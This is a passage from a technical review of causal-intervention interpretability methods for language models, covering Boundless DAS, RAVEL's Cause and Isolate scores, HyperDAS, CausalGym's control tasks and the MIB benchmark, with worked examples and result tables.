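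A control with random weights shows why the transfer tests matter. In an untrained network of the same design, Boundless DAS reached IIAs of up to 69%, close to the 66% expected from always giving the most frequent answer. It had found directions that made the network output "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them, and could equally find directions for "dog" or "give". The IIA fell to 0% in every transfer test and in a second untrained network with different random weights. Wu and colleagues expect such accidental structure to be more common in very large models, which agrees with what Geiger and colleagues saw when they widened an untrained layer. Later researchers reused the price task to test penalties that keep patched states natural.

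When searches in Alpaca succeeded, each variable ended up with 5% to 10% of the state, or roughly 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions. IIA stayed stable as the boundaries narrowed. When searches failed, the width shrank to zero.

### When the search selects half of the state

Later searches have not always ended with such a small subspace. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used Boundless DAS to search Olmo-3-7B for the carry in addition. Olmo-3-7B is an open model whose developers also released versions from intermediate stages of its training. Dalton searched the version that had only undergone supervised fine-tuning and the final version, which had also undergone preference training and reinforcement learning.

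The carry is a good test because its correct effect is known exactly. For example, if the base problem is 2314 + 1423 = 3737 and the source problem is 2418 + 1229 = 3647, both answers have 7 as the units digit, but only the source carries a 1 into the tens column. Copying that carry into the base should change only the tens digit, from 3 to 4, giving 3747. Dalton's pairs followed this design, and an intervention counted as a success only if the model wrote the complete expected answer.

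Dalton trained on 1,024 pairs and used 256 others to choose among four layers, two positions and three random starts. The best site for both versions was layer 7, just before the model computes the target column.

| Result | Fine-tuned version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in the subspace | 2,137 (52.2%) | 2,102 (51.3%) |
| Complete expected answer on 64 held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
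| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The expected answer appeared for only one of the 64 held-out pairs in the fine-tuned version and eight in the final version. Scores on the pairs used to choose the site were similarly low, at 3.1% and 9.4% respectively, so the held-out pairs were not unusually hard.

Even a higher IIA would have been difficult to interpret with subspaces this big. Swapping a random subspace with 52% of the dimensions transfers, on average, 52% of the squared difference between the two states, compared with 5% for a subspace with 5% of the dimensions. A successful swap of the smaller subspace is therefore much stronger evidence of where the variable is. When the subspace is the entire state, subspace patching becomes whole-state patching, which can identify a layer and position but not a direction.

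Localisation also requires that the swap leave everything else unchanged. In the fine-tuned version, swapping half the state disturbed other digits in more than a third of cases. The final version preserved them in 90.3% of cases, but this is weak evidence of localisation because the swap also rarely changed the target digit, and a patch that does nothing would preserve every digit.

The selected size is weak evidence about how many dimensions the carry occupies. The loss that Wu and colleagues published has no term that rewards a smaller subspace, so training shrinks the subspace only if the extra dimensions make the answers worse. When no size works, training may barely change the size, and a search that started halfway would then produce numbers like Dalton's.

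*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds a penalty on size and limits the search to 128 dimensions. It searches the Pythia language models for the information that distinguishes low-frequency from high-frequency inputs. IIA was 100% in every model, with about 29 of 512 dimensions in the smallest and about 12 of 2,048 (0.6% of the state) in Pythia-1.4b. The task is different, so the contrast with the carry does not show that a penalty would have made Dalton's search succeed. But a penalised search can find a small subspace when one is enough, and the size it finds is more informative than one found without a penalty.

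Dalton's failure does not show that the carry is absent. Linear probes predicted the incoming carry from the last token of the prompt with 71% to 74% accuracy, against 57% for always guessing the more common value. However, whole-state patching did no better than the learned subspaces. After testing 31 layer boundaries on a small set of problems, Dalton replaced the states at eight consecutive tokens in layer 27 on 64 separate pairs and never got the complete expected answer. The carry may be spread over more tokens or layers, or the model may not add column by column as the high-level model assumes. The search may also have had too little data, since Wu and colleagues used about 20 times as many examples to train a rotation of the same size.

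### Telling subspaces apart by transfer

Transfer tests can also check whether two searches have found the same thing. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies sentences that introduce a technician as "they" and then call a customer "she", after which the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. It could use the technician's stated pronoun ("they"), the most recent pronoun ("she") or the occupation's stereotypical pronoun ("he"). The researchers trained Boundless DAS for each of these mechanisms, froze the three rotations, and tested each on three datasets. In each dataset, two of the mechanisms give the same answer for the source input.

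In Qwen2.5-7B, the rotation for the most recent pronoun had IIAs of 90%, 78% and 53% on the three datasets. The rotation for the stated pronoun had IIAs of 32%, 34% and 94%, and the rotation for the stereotype had IIAs of 39%, 37% and 81%. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the stated pronoun and the stereotype have overlapping subspaces, while the most recent pronoun has a separate one.

This conclusion also depends on the sizes of the subspaces. Two subspaces that each contain half of the state could transfer well to each other's datasets just because both contain a lot of information. Trinley and colleagues report IIAs and layers but not subspace sizes, so similar scores may not mean that the model represents the two concepts in the same way. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two rotations also came from different layers, 14 and 7, so their directions can't be compared directly.

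### Finding the inputs on which an alignment holds

Most of the scores in the pronoun study lie between chance and 100%, and an average of 78%, say, is ambiguous. The alignment might be slightly unreliable on every input, or it might work perfectly on some inputs and fail on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find out:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
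2. Find an alignment with DAS or another method.
3. Run the interchange intervention on every pair of inputs, in both directions. Connect two inputs if both results match the high-level causal model, then look for large groups in which nearly all pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

The connections form the interchangeability graph. A group in which every pair is connected is a clique, and the alignment has an IIA of 100% on it. Finding the largest clique is computationally hard, and a few stray failures can break up a useful group, so Li and colleagues accept groups in which 98% of the pairs are connected. Their search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and repeatedly adds the input that keeps the group densest. Testing all pairs takes a lot of computation, about 262,000 interventions for 512 inputs.

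Li and colleagues' clearest result comes from a version of GPT-2 small they trained on a logic task. The model takes six tokens and must output the value of (A and B) or C, where A, B and C are comparisons between pairs of tokens. They used DAS to look for the final answer at a position in layer 7 where the model had not yet finished computing it, and reached an IIA of about 78%. The graph split into one group where "A and B" was false, so the answer depended only on C, and another where "A and B" was true, so the answer was always True.

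We would expect this split if the subspace stores C rather than the answer. Swapping C gives the right result when the base and source agree on "A and B", but can fail when they differ. If A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, such a subspace should have an IIA of 81%, close to the measured 78%. Li and colleagues then repeated the procedure for "A and B" at an earlier site and separated A from B. The resulting high-level model was (A and B) or C, rather than the logically equivalent (A or C) and (B or C).

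The method also worked with whole-state patching. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct was given ten sentences of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who filled a particular container. The proposed high-level variable was the position of the relevant sentence in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were interchangeable, but the alignment held well for the first three sentences and the last one, and failed for the six in between. A classifier that used only the sentence's position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used features from a sparse autoencoder reached 98%. These results on new inputs are stronger evidence than high scores within a group, which are partly a result of Li and colleagues choosing groups for their high IIA.

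The third experiment used facts about cities from the RAVEL benchmark. Li and colleagues trained a version of DAS to change a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B without changing its other attributes. The IIA on held-out cities was 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were interchangeable. The graph contained one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace represents a few major languages rather than language in general.

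A simpler explanation fits the same result. When the base and source cities share a language, the expected answer is the one the model already gives, so a patch with no effect passes every test within the group. The same is true of the logic-task group where the answer was always True, but not of the group where it depended on C, because many swaps there have to change the answer. Counting how many of each group's successful swaps changed the output would therefore make the results more informative.

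## Changing one attribute and leaving others alone in the RAVEL benchmark

DAS may find a subspace where swapping values changes the country a language model gives for a city, but the swap may also change the city's language and continent. Such a subspace holds more than the country, and perhaps the city's whole identity. Measuring only the effect on the country answer would miss this. Huang, Wu and colleagues therefore built the *RAVEL* benchmark to measure whether an intervention changes the intended attribute and leaves the others alone. They also added a term to the DAS loss that penalises unwanted changes.

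Training a subspace only to change the target attribute can favour one that mixes attributes. Suppose the first coordinate of a state determines the country answer, the second determines the language answer, and the source city's state differs from the base city's by 5 in both. Patching along (1, 0) moves the country coordinate by 5 and leaves the language coordinate unchanged. The difference between the states has a component of 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 = 7 along (0.8, 0.6), so patching along that direction moves the country coordinate by 5.6 and the language coordinate by 4.2. The mixed direction has the larger effect on the country because the two cities differ in both coordinates.

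### Prompts and scores

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with 23 attributes in total. It has 3,552 cities, each with a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. A base input is a prompt that the model should complete with one attribute, as in "Paris is in the continent of" or "People in Paris speak". A source input mentions another city and need not prompt for any attribute, as in "Tokyo is a large city".

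Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, an open model, on entities and prompts that it handled well. Its accuracy on the 800 cities they kept was 97.1%. They patched the state at the last token of the entity's name. Llama2-7B processes text from left to right, so in "People in Paris speak" the state at "Paris" cannot depend on "speak" and has to be usable for whatever question follows.

Suppose we want to change the country attribute of Paris to that of Tokyo. The table compares the answers the benchmark requires with those of a hypothetical patched model.

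| Question about Paris | Required answer | Patched model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | Japan |
| Continent | Europe | Asia |
| Language | French | Japanese |
| Time zone | Europe/Paris | Europe/Paris |
| Latitude | 49 | 49 |
| Longitude | 2 | 2 |

The Cause score is the share of questions about the target attribute that the model answers with the source's value. Here it is 100%. The Isolate score is the share of questions about other attributes that the model still answers with the base's value, averaged over those attributes. Three of the five other attributes are unchanged, so it is 60%. The Disentangle score is the average of the two scores, or 80%.

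The required answers place the city in both Japan and Europe, which no real city could satisfy. Requiring both answers makes sense only if the network stores country and continent separately at the site. If later layers work out the continent from the country, no subspace at that site can pass both tests. Huang and colleagues accept that a perfect score may be impossible, and if no method can separate two attributes, they treat that as a finding about the network.

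### The plain and multi-task losses

For a target attribute A, the plain DAS loss in RAVEL is

L_Cause(A) = CE(patched answer about A, source's value of A).

Unlike the loss for the conjunction network, it includes no pairs on which the answer should stay the same. Multi-task DAS adds them:

L(A) = L_Cause(A) + average over B ≠ A of CE(patched answer about B, base's value of B).

Because the second term is an average, the five other attributes of a city together count as much as the target. Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions out of 4,096 and chose among them using separate validation data. Larger subspaces generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Isolate score.

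### The 2024 results

The table gives Disentangle scores for Llama2-7B, averaged over the five entity types. One column gives scores on entities absent from training, and the other gives scores on new prompts about entities seen in training.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear probe (R-LACE) | 48.8% | 50.9% |
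| Mask over single neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Whole-state patching is bound to do badly because it copies everything in the state at "Tokyo", whichever attribute we want to change. When asked about the continent, the patched model gives the same answer whether we want to change the continent or the country. The correct answer is "Asia" in the first case and "Europe" in the second, so the model fails at least one of the two tests. Cause and Isolate therefore cannot average more than 50% unless the two cities share a continent.

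A patch that does nothing also scores about 50%, because its Cause score is near zero and its Isolate score is near 100%. Whole-state patching scored lower, which suggests that the patched model often gave neither entity's value.

By this standard, the sparse autoencoder and the probe did about as well as leaving the network alone. For the languages of new cities, the autoencoder had an Isolate score of 91.8% but a Cause score of only 5.0%. This is weak evidence about autoencoders in general, because the ones tested were small models from 2024, with 16,384 entries, and a linear classifier chose which entries to swap. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, trains a mask to choose them instead.

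The random-subspace baseline is just as high in newer models. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) compares methods on the country, continent and language of cities. Half of the test pairs contain a question about the target attribute. Averaged over layers, random subspaces scored 50% to 62% in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. DAS scored 7 to 14 points higher than a random subspace on the same attribute.

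The separate scores show what the isolation term changed. These are for new cities in Llama2-7B.

| Target attribute | DAS: Cause | DAS: Isolate | Multi-task: Cause | Multi-task: Isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 83.8% | 30.1% | 65.6% | 82.7% |
| Continent | 86.4% | 67.3% | 69.2% | 92.1% |
| Language | 74.0% | 36.3% | 51.7% | 86.4% |
| Average of all six | 73.0% | 51.3% | 57.1% | 89.8% |

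Plain DAS changed the country in 84% of cases, but it also changed most of the other answers. Its Disentangle score for the country was 57%, not far above the score for doing nothing, while multi-task DAS reached 74%. Adding the isolation term lowered the Cause score by 16 points on average and raised the Isolate score by 38 points.

Some attributes remained hard to separate. Swapping the continent subspace found by plain DAS also changed the time zone 62% of the time, partly because an answer like "Europe/Paris" begins with the continent. Country and language stayed entangled even with the isolation term, as did latitude and longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, although their objectives differed, so the cause is probably in the model rather than in any one method. Multi-task DAS isolated the country better at the deeper of two layers, with an Isolate score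 of about 50% at layer 8 and 80% at layer 16.

### HyperDAS

Multi-task DAS needs a separate search for every attribute, and the researcher has to choose the token. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, automated both steps with a hypernetwork, a second network whose output determines how to intervene on the first. The layer is still fixed in advance. For each pair of inputs, the method works as follows:

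1. A transformer with eight layers takes in a description such as "the country of a city". It also attends to the target model's states on the base and source inputs, at every layer. Its output is a vector e that represents the concept in this context.
2. Using e, the hypernetwork scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, along with the option of leaving the base token alone. For each base token, it converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
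3. A small network turns e into another vector v, which defines the Householder reflection H = I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv). Applying H to a matrix P₀, whose 128 perpendicular columns are shared by all concepts, gives the subspace P = HP₀.
4. At each base token, the new state is base state + PPᵀ(weighted average state − base state). The weighted average combines the source states and the unchanged base state, using the weights from step 2.

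The reflection keeps the columns of P perpendicular, but it also limits how much the subspaces can differ. H leaves every direction perpendicular to v unchanged, so P shares at least 127 of its 128 dimensions with P₀, and any two subspaces from the same hypernetwork share at least 126. If HyperDAS separates country from language, it must do so through the remaining one or two dimensions or through its choice of tokens.

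The training loss is

L = L_RAVEL + λL_sparse.

L_RAVEL is the cross-entropy between the patched answer and the required one. The required answer is the source's value if the question matches the description and the base's value otherwise, so L_RAVEL includes both parts of the multi-task loss. L_sparse discourages the hypernetwork from copying one source token to many places by adding the sum of that token's weights to the loss when the sum exceeds 1. If "Paris" in the source has weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on three base tokens, L_sparse adds 2.3, whereas a single weight of 0.9 would add nothing. Sun and colleagues increased λ from 0 to as much as 1.5 in the second half of training.

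Fractional weights make the choice of tokens trainable. At test time, HyperDAS keeps a pairing only if its weight is the highest in both its row and its column, so each source token is copied to at most one base token.

### Results against multi-task DAS

Sun and colleagues compared the methods on Llama3-8B. They trained one version of HyperDAS with no constraint on which tokens it paired and a symmetric version that had to treat base and source alike. The table gives Disentangle scores, with a separate HyperDAS hypernetwork trained for each entity type.

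| Entity type | Multi-task DAS | HyperDAS | Symmetric HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 67% | 82% | 84% |
| Nobel laureates | 75% | 75% | 74% |
| Occupations | 69% | 75% | 68% |
| Physical objects | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| Verbs | 77% | 96% | 63% |
| Average | 76% | 85% | 77% |

Most of the advantage of unconstrained HyperDAS comes from cities and verbs. A single hypernetwork for all five types averaged 81%, still above multi-task DAS, but the symmetric version fell to 55%. HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation to train on the country attribute. These scores are not comparable with those from 2024 because the model is different and the verb task includes only two of the original four attributes.

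Sun and colleagues trained HyperDAS on all 3,552 cities in RAVEL and tested it with new prompts about 3,374 of the same cities. The results therefore do not show whether HyperDAS works on unfamiliar cities, which is one of the two things the original benchmark tested.

### Finding information or injecting it

A hypernetwork can learn facts of its own. It has access to the source states, so it could recognise Paris and choose a v that pushes the answer towards "France", whether or not the target model stores the country in that direction. DAS has less freedom because it must use the same subspace for every pair. Sun and colleagues warn that supervised methods have an incentive to "hack" an evaluation without uncovering the model's causal structure, and they describe several restrictions meant to prevent this.

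A hypernetwork could take a shortcut on the isolation half of the task. Suppose the description is "the latitude of the city" and the base input ends with "is a city in the country of". The answer should not change, and a hypernetwork with access to the word "country" could use it to decide to leave the state alone. It would then get a perfect Isolate score without separating latitude from country. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues hide the base prompt from the mention of the attribute onward, so the hypernetwork cannot condition its choice on the question.

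An ablation confirms that this shortcut matters. Replacing the subspace with the whole state gave a Cause score of 0.8% and an Isolate score of 97.4% on cities. When the question is hidden, whole-state patching cannot satisfy both halves of the loss, and the trained method almost never intervened.

The restriction to one-to-one pairings is meant to exclude interventions that score well during training but that Sun and colleagues regard as closer to steering the model than to interpreting it. In tests on occupations, they tried three strengths of the sparsity loss, and all three scored about 94% with fractional weights. Without the sparsity loss, the hypernetwork copied one source token to most of the base tokens. When the loss was too strong, the hypernetwork blended all the source states together, and the method failed entirely once the pairings had to be one-to-one.

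The strictest requirement is symmetry, which means that if a concept has a location, we should be able to read it and change it there. For cities with three-token names, the unconstrained version read the last token in at least 95% of source prompts but usually wrote to the second-last token of the base prompt. Because it read and wrote at different positions, even a successful swap is weaker evidence that either position normally carries the attribute. The symmetric version used the last token for both reading and writing. It kept its advantage on cities, but on average it was only about one point better than multi-task DAS.

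In another ablation, removing the hypernetwork's attention to the target model's states lowered the Cause score on cities only from 70.8% to 68.2%, but lowered the Isolate score from 93.9% to 83.9%. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on computing a new subspace for each pair. However, the token scores still used the states, so the intervention could still adapt to the input.

### What the isolation term excludes and permits

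Swapping a subspace that holds a city's identity changes every answer, so the subspace fails the isolation test. The term also penalises the mixed direction in the two-coordinate example, which changes the language by 4.2, whereas (1, 0) does not change it.

But a subspace can score well on isolation just by having little effect, like the carry subspace in Olmo-3-7B. For the past tense of new verbs, plain DAS had a Cause score of 92.0% and an Isolate score of 11.9%, while multi-task DAS had 1.2% and 88.4%. Plain DAS had probably found a subspace that encodes the verb itself, which also determines its other forms. When the multi-task loss penalised changes to those forms, training settled on a subspace that had almost no effect.

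The same problem occurs in a milder form with city languages. With new prompts, multi-task DAS had an Isolate score of 90.3% but changed the language only 20.0% of the time. The language subspace that Li and colleagues found with the same method worked only within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities.

A country subspace with high Cause and Isolate scores could still carry the currency, because the test covers only the attributes on its list. Like IIA, both scores ignore margins, and Tanyel and Ayvaz re-measured RAVEL tasks in 2026 with margins in mind. The subspace might also include a dormant direction, one that hardly varies across normal inputs but would change the output if it did. If later layers translate changes along that direction into changes in the country answer alone, the direction passes both tests even though the model does not normally use it.

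## Learned directions compared with other methods in CausalGym and MIB

RAVEL scores an intervention partly on whether it leaves other answers unchanged. Other benchmarks mainly measure whether an intervention produces the intended answer, and DAS usually does best on them. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared DAS with six other ways of choosing a direction. Only DAS was trained on the intervention's effect, so the ranking also compares that objective with several that use only the model's representations. In MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025, most of the competing methods are also trained on the effect, but they choose from different sets of candidates.

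### Grammar tasks scored in log odds

Arora and colleagues turned SyntaxGym, a collection of English grammar tests, into 29 templates. Each template generates pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in one feature and therefore need different next words. For example, the base input "The author near the senators" needs "is", and the source input "The authors near the senators" needs "are". The nearest noun is plural in both, so the model has to keep track of the subject. Another task tests words like "any", which need a negation earlier in the sentence. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but if "The" replaces "No", it should continue with "some".

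The models were nine members of the Pythia family, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. On average across the tasks, the smallest model gave the right word 62% of the time and the largest 89%.

Each method supplies one direction, and the intervention is subspace patching along it. If p stands for the model's probabilities before the patch and p* for those after it, the score in the example above is

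log [p*(are) / p*(is)] − log [p(are) / p(is)],

which is the rise in the logit difference. Suppose the model favours "is" by 8 to 1 before the patch and "are" by 4 to 1 after it. The score is then log 32, or about 3.5. A patch that only weakens the preference for "is" from 8 to 1 to 2 to 1 still scores log 4, or about 1.4, although IIA would count it as a failure. The score also has no upper limit.

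Arora and colleagues patched the last token of each part of the sentence, one layer at a time. They kept the largest effect in each layer, then averaged these effects over layers. They reasoned that information about the feature has to pass through some position in every layer to reach the output, so a good method should find an effect in every layer. They trained each search on 400 pairs and scored it on 100 others, but they also used those 100 pairs to choose the best part of the sentence.

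### The published ranking

DAS minimised the cross-entropy of the source sentence's answer. The two sentences in a pair always differ in the relevant feature, so training included no pairs on which the answer should stay the same. In the two-neuron network, such pairs stopped the search from turning the direction too far.

Among the other methods, the linear probe, difference of means and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) use the states and their class labels, such as singular or plural. LDA starts from the difference of means and gives less weight to directions along which states of the same class vary a lot. Principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means use no labels. PCA takes the direction along which the states vary most, and k-means sorts the states into two clusters and takes the difference between their centres. The baseline is a random direction.

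The table gives the published scores for three of the nine models, averaged over all tasks.

| Method | 14 million parameters | 1 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 10.74 | 9.95 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Difference of means | 1.04 | 3.17 | 2.91 |
| k-means | 0.50 | 2.13 | 1.87 |
| PCA | 0.48 | 2.07 | 1.81 |
| LDA | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

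DAS scored 2.4 to 3.4 times as high as the probe at every size. The scale is logarithmic, so these ratios understate the gap. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the probe's score of 3.66 multiplies the odds by about 39, and DAS's score of 10.74 multiplies them by about 46,000. The exact scores are out of date because Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the base and source token positions, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. DAS still comes first on those tasks after the correction.

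LDA barely beats a random direction, even though it uses the same labels as the probe. One likely reason is that a patch can move the state only as far as the two inputs differ along the chosen direction. Suppose the class means differ by (4, 1), and the variance within each class is 16 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the second. LDA divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 0.25 and 4, so its direction is almost entirely along the second coordinate. This direction separates the classes well, but a patch along it moves the state by only 1.25 on average, compared with 4.12 for difference of means.

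### A control task with arbitrary answers

DAS might perform best because it is flexible, rather than because of anything it found in the network. Researchers had already faced this problem with probes, which can reach high accuracy by memorising labels. They usually addressed it with a control task that used arbitrary labels, and Arora and colleagues adapted this task to interventions.

CausalGym's control task keeps the sentences and the classes but replaces the two answers with "dog" and "give". In the gender task, for example, a patch that should have changed "he" to "she" must instead change "dog" to "give". No grammatical mechanism links a noun's gender to these words. Selectivity is the effect on the original task minus the effect on the control, calculated for each layer and part of the sentence.

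| Model | DAS: effect | DAS: selectivity | Probe: selectivity | Difference of means: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70 million | 7.60 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

In the model with 1 billion parameters, DAS leads the probe by 7.08 on the original score but trails it by 0.90 in selectivity. The probe is more selective than DAS in all six models with at least 160 million parameters, and difference of means is also more selective than DAS in the three largest. Arora and colleagues conclude that access to the model's outputs during training accounts for much of DAS's advantage.

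The control keeps the same classes, so the probe and difference of means return the same directions as before, and these are unlikely to favour "give" over "dog". Their selectivity is therefore close to their original effect, or higher if the patch moves the control answers the wrong way. DAS, however, trains a new direction for the new answers, so its selectivity is the original direction's effect minus the new direction's effect.

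Selectivity therefore measures the method more than the direction it found. Suppose DAS finds exactly the direction the network uses, with an effect of 9, and a second search finds another direction that shifts "dog" to "give" with an effect of 7. The selectivity is only 2, even though the first direction is right. The low value means that an effect of 9 is weak evidence for a direction, because the same search can produce an effect of 7 where no mechanism exists.

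Whole-state patching is another comparison, because it learns nothing and so cannot adapt to arbitrary answers. Tanyel and Ayvaz used CausalGym's published tables to calculate the ratio of DAS's selectivity to that of whole-state patching. The median ratio over tasks ranged from 0.52 to 1.70 across the nine models and was above 1 only in the two smallest.

### Effects in a network that has learned nothing

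Arora and colleagues also applied DAS to checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model saved during training. They used two tasks, the one with "any" and one in which "who" or "that" determines whether a later preposition needs an object. DAS found an effect at every checkpoint, including the initial one, whose weights were still random.

A random network has no grammar, but it still passes differences between inputs forward. "No" and "The" produce different states, and changing those states alters the scores of the possible next words, so DAS only has to find a direction that links the difference in states to the change in scores.

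To see how, let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the log odds between the two answers, which says how fast the log odds change as the state moves in each direction. For small changes, patching along a direction d has the effect

(w · d) × (d · Δ).

Suppose Δ = (4, 0) and w = (0, 3). Copying the whole state changes only the first coordinate, which does not affect the output, so the effect is zero. A probe or a difference of means would give the direction (1, 0), which also has zero effect. But patching along (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two vectors, moves the state by 2.83. The log odds rise by 2.12 per unit, so the total effect is 6. Swapping the base and source changes the signs of both Δ and the effect, as it should, so the same direction works in both cases.

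Two unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the example resembles a random network. A method can find Δ from the states alone, but it needs access to the output to find w. DAS can therefore produce an effect in a random network, or with arbitrary answers, when the probe cannot.

The direction also has to work for many pairs at once, which is easy in the two tasks above because they contrast the same two words each time. In a task with 40 different nouns, the differences between singular and plural may have nothing in common in an untrained network. Even then, a state with 2,048 dimensions is large enough that, for any 20 of the nouns, some direction assigns high values to those 20 and low values to the rest, provided the nouns' vectors are linearly independent. Testing on new sentences would not detect this if they used the same nouns. This may explain why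 Geiger and colleagues saw IIA rise above chance in untrained networks only after they made the layer very wide.

Such effects are easier to detect with the log odds score than with IIA, because the log odds score also measures shifts too small to change the answer. A non-zero effect at the start of training therefore does not show that DAS fully controlled the output.

Changes during training are more informative than the effect at any single point. In the "any" task, the effect after 1,000 training steps was at the word that differs between the two sentences ("No" or "The"), in every layer but the last, and at the main verb, where the model predicts the next word. By step 2,000, the auxiliary verb had become important in the middle layers, and the effect at "No" or "The" was limited to the early layers. By step 3,000, the word "that" had also become an intermediate location. Arora and colleagues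 infer that the model first learns to move the information directly to the output and later learns to move it through intermediate locations. The probe had smaller effects than DAS, but the two methods largely agreed on which parts of the sentence mattered in each layer. Because the probe's direction did not depend on the output, this agreement supports the DAS results on where the effects occur, but not on how large they are.

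### MIB's causal variables

MIB covers tasks beyond grammar and scores methods differently from CausalGym. It has one track for circuits (the sets of components and connections behind a behaviour) and another for causal variables. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, each tested only on tasks where its accuracy is at least 75%. The causal-variable track uses arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, school science questions, RAVEL's prompts about cities, and indirect object identification. In the last task, the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary".

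A method in this track must provide a featuriser, a function that converts a state into a list of features and back. It must also identify which features carry the variable, so that the benchmark can swap them between inputs. In DAS, the featuriser is a learned rotation. Three of the alternatives use fixed features and learn by gradient descent which ones to swap. Their features are single neurons, principal components and the entries of a sparse autoencoder, respectively. The last baseline, whole-state patching, swaps the full vector.

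For multiple-choice questions, the high-level causal model first computes the position of the correct option and then the letter to output. Suppose the base labels its options A to D, while the source labels them P to S and its second option is correct. Copying the position from the source should make the model answer "B" on the base, whereas copying the letter should make it answer "Q".

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists MIB's baselines next to newer entries. The table gives the IIA for Llama-3.1-8B averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

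| What the method swaps | Answer letter | Position of the right option | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 94% (100%) | 77% (91%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected neurons | 86% (100%) | 66% (73%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected autoencoder entries | 80% (99%) | 58% (65%) | 38% (55%) |
| Selected principal components | 65% (99%) | 53% (74%) | 37% (56%) |
| Whole state | 77% (100%) | 46% (68%) | 35% (45%) |

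DAS has its clearest advantage on the position variable, where its best layer scores 17 points higher than the next method's. It also leads on the RAVEL cities. At the best layer for the answer letter, however, all methods score 99% or 100%, including whole-state patching, which does slightly better than DAS in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Choosing a subspace adds nothing when the layer is right and nothing else in the state interferes.

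DAS's lead on the answer letter therefore comes from the other layers. Whole-state patching may fail there because it copies information that interferes with the answer, while DAS leaves that information out. Alternatively, the network may not yet have computed the letter, or may already have copied it elsewhere, and DAS may have found another way to change the output. Either explanation would give DAS a higher average score across layers.

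DAS scores lower on the carry in Gemma-2-2B than the three methods that select fixed features. Its IIA averages 31% and reaches 35% at its best layer, while theirs averages 32% or 33% and reaches 43% or 44%. Any group of neurons spans a subspace that DAS could have chosen, so the gap cannot be due to neurons expressing something that subspaces cannot. The search may have stopped at a poor solution or used a subspace of the wrong size, so the best score from a learned direction is not always the best a direction could achieve.

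Sparse autoencoders do poorly. The table has scores for both selected autoencoder entries and selected neurons in 12 combinations of model and variable. The autoencoder entries have a lower average score in every combination, by a mean of about 5 points. At the best layer, they score higher in three combinations, each time by one point. The comparison is fairer to autoencoders than a test of single entries would be, because gradient descent could choose any combination of entries. If an autoencoder separates concepts better than the network's own neurons do, swapping its entries should have worked better than swapping neurons.

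### Entries that beat DAS

In the 2025 shared task, researchers could submit new methods for MIB, and one team entered the causal-variable track. It submitted two extensions of DAS. The non-linear one passes the features x through a small network during training,

x̂ = tanh(W₂ GELU(W₁x)),

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and GELU and tanh are fixed curves applied to each number separately. The simpler version, which the organisers call orthogonal, keeps only the tanh. Their scores for Llama-3.1-8B, again averaged over layers, are as follows.

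| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal version | Non-linear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75% | 84% | 83% |
| City's country | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| City's language | 63% | 72% | 72% |
| Carry in addition | 54% | 53% | not entered |
| Position of the right option | 77% | not entered | 81% |
| Answer letter | 94% | not entered | 95% |

Arad and colleagues report significant gains across tasks and models, but the large gains are all on cities. Results on the carry did not improve, and the multiple-choice gains of 1 to 4 points come from a test set with only 50 questions. The non-linear version's extra layer made almost no difference on cities.

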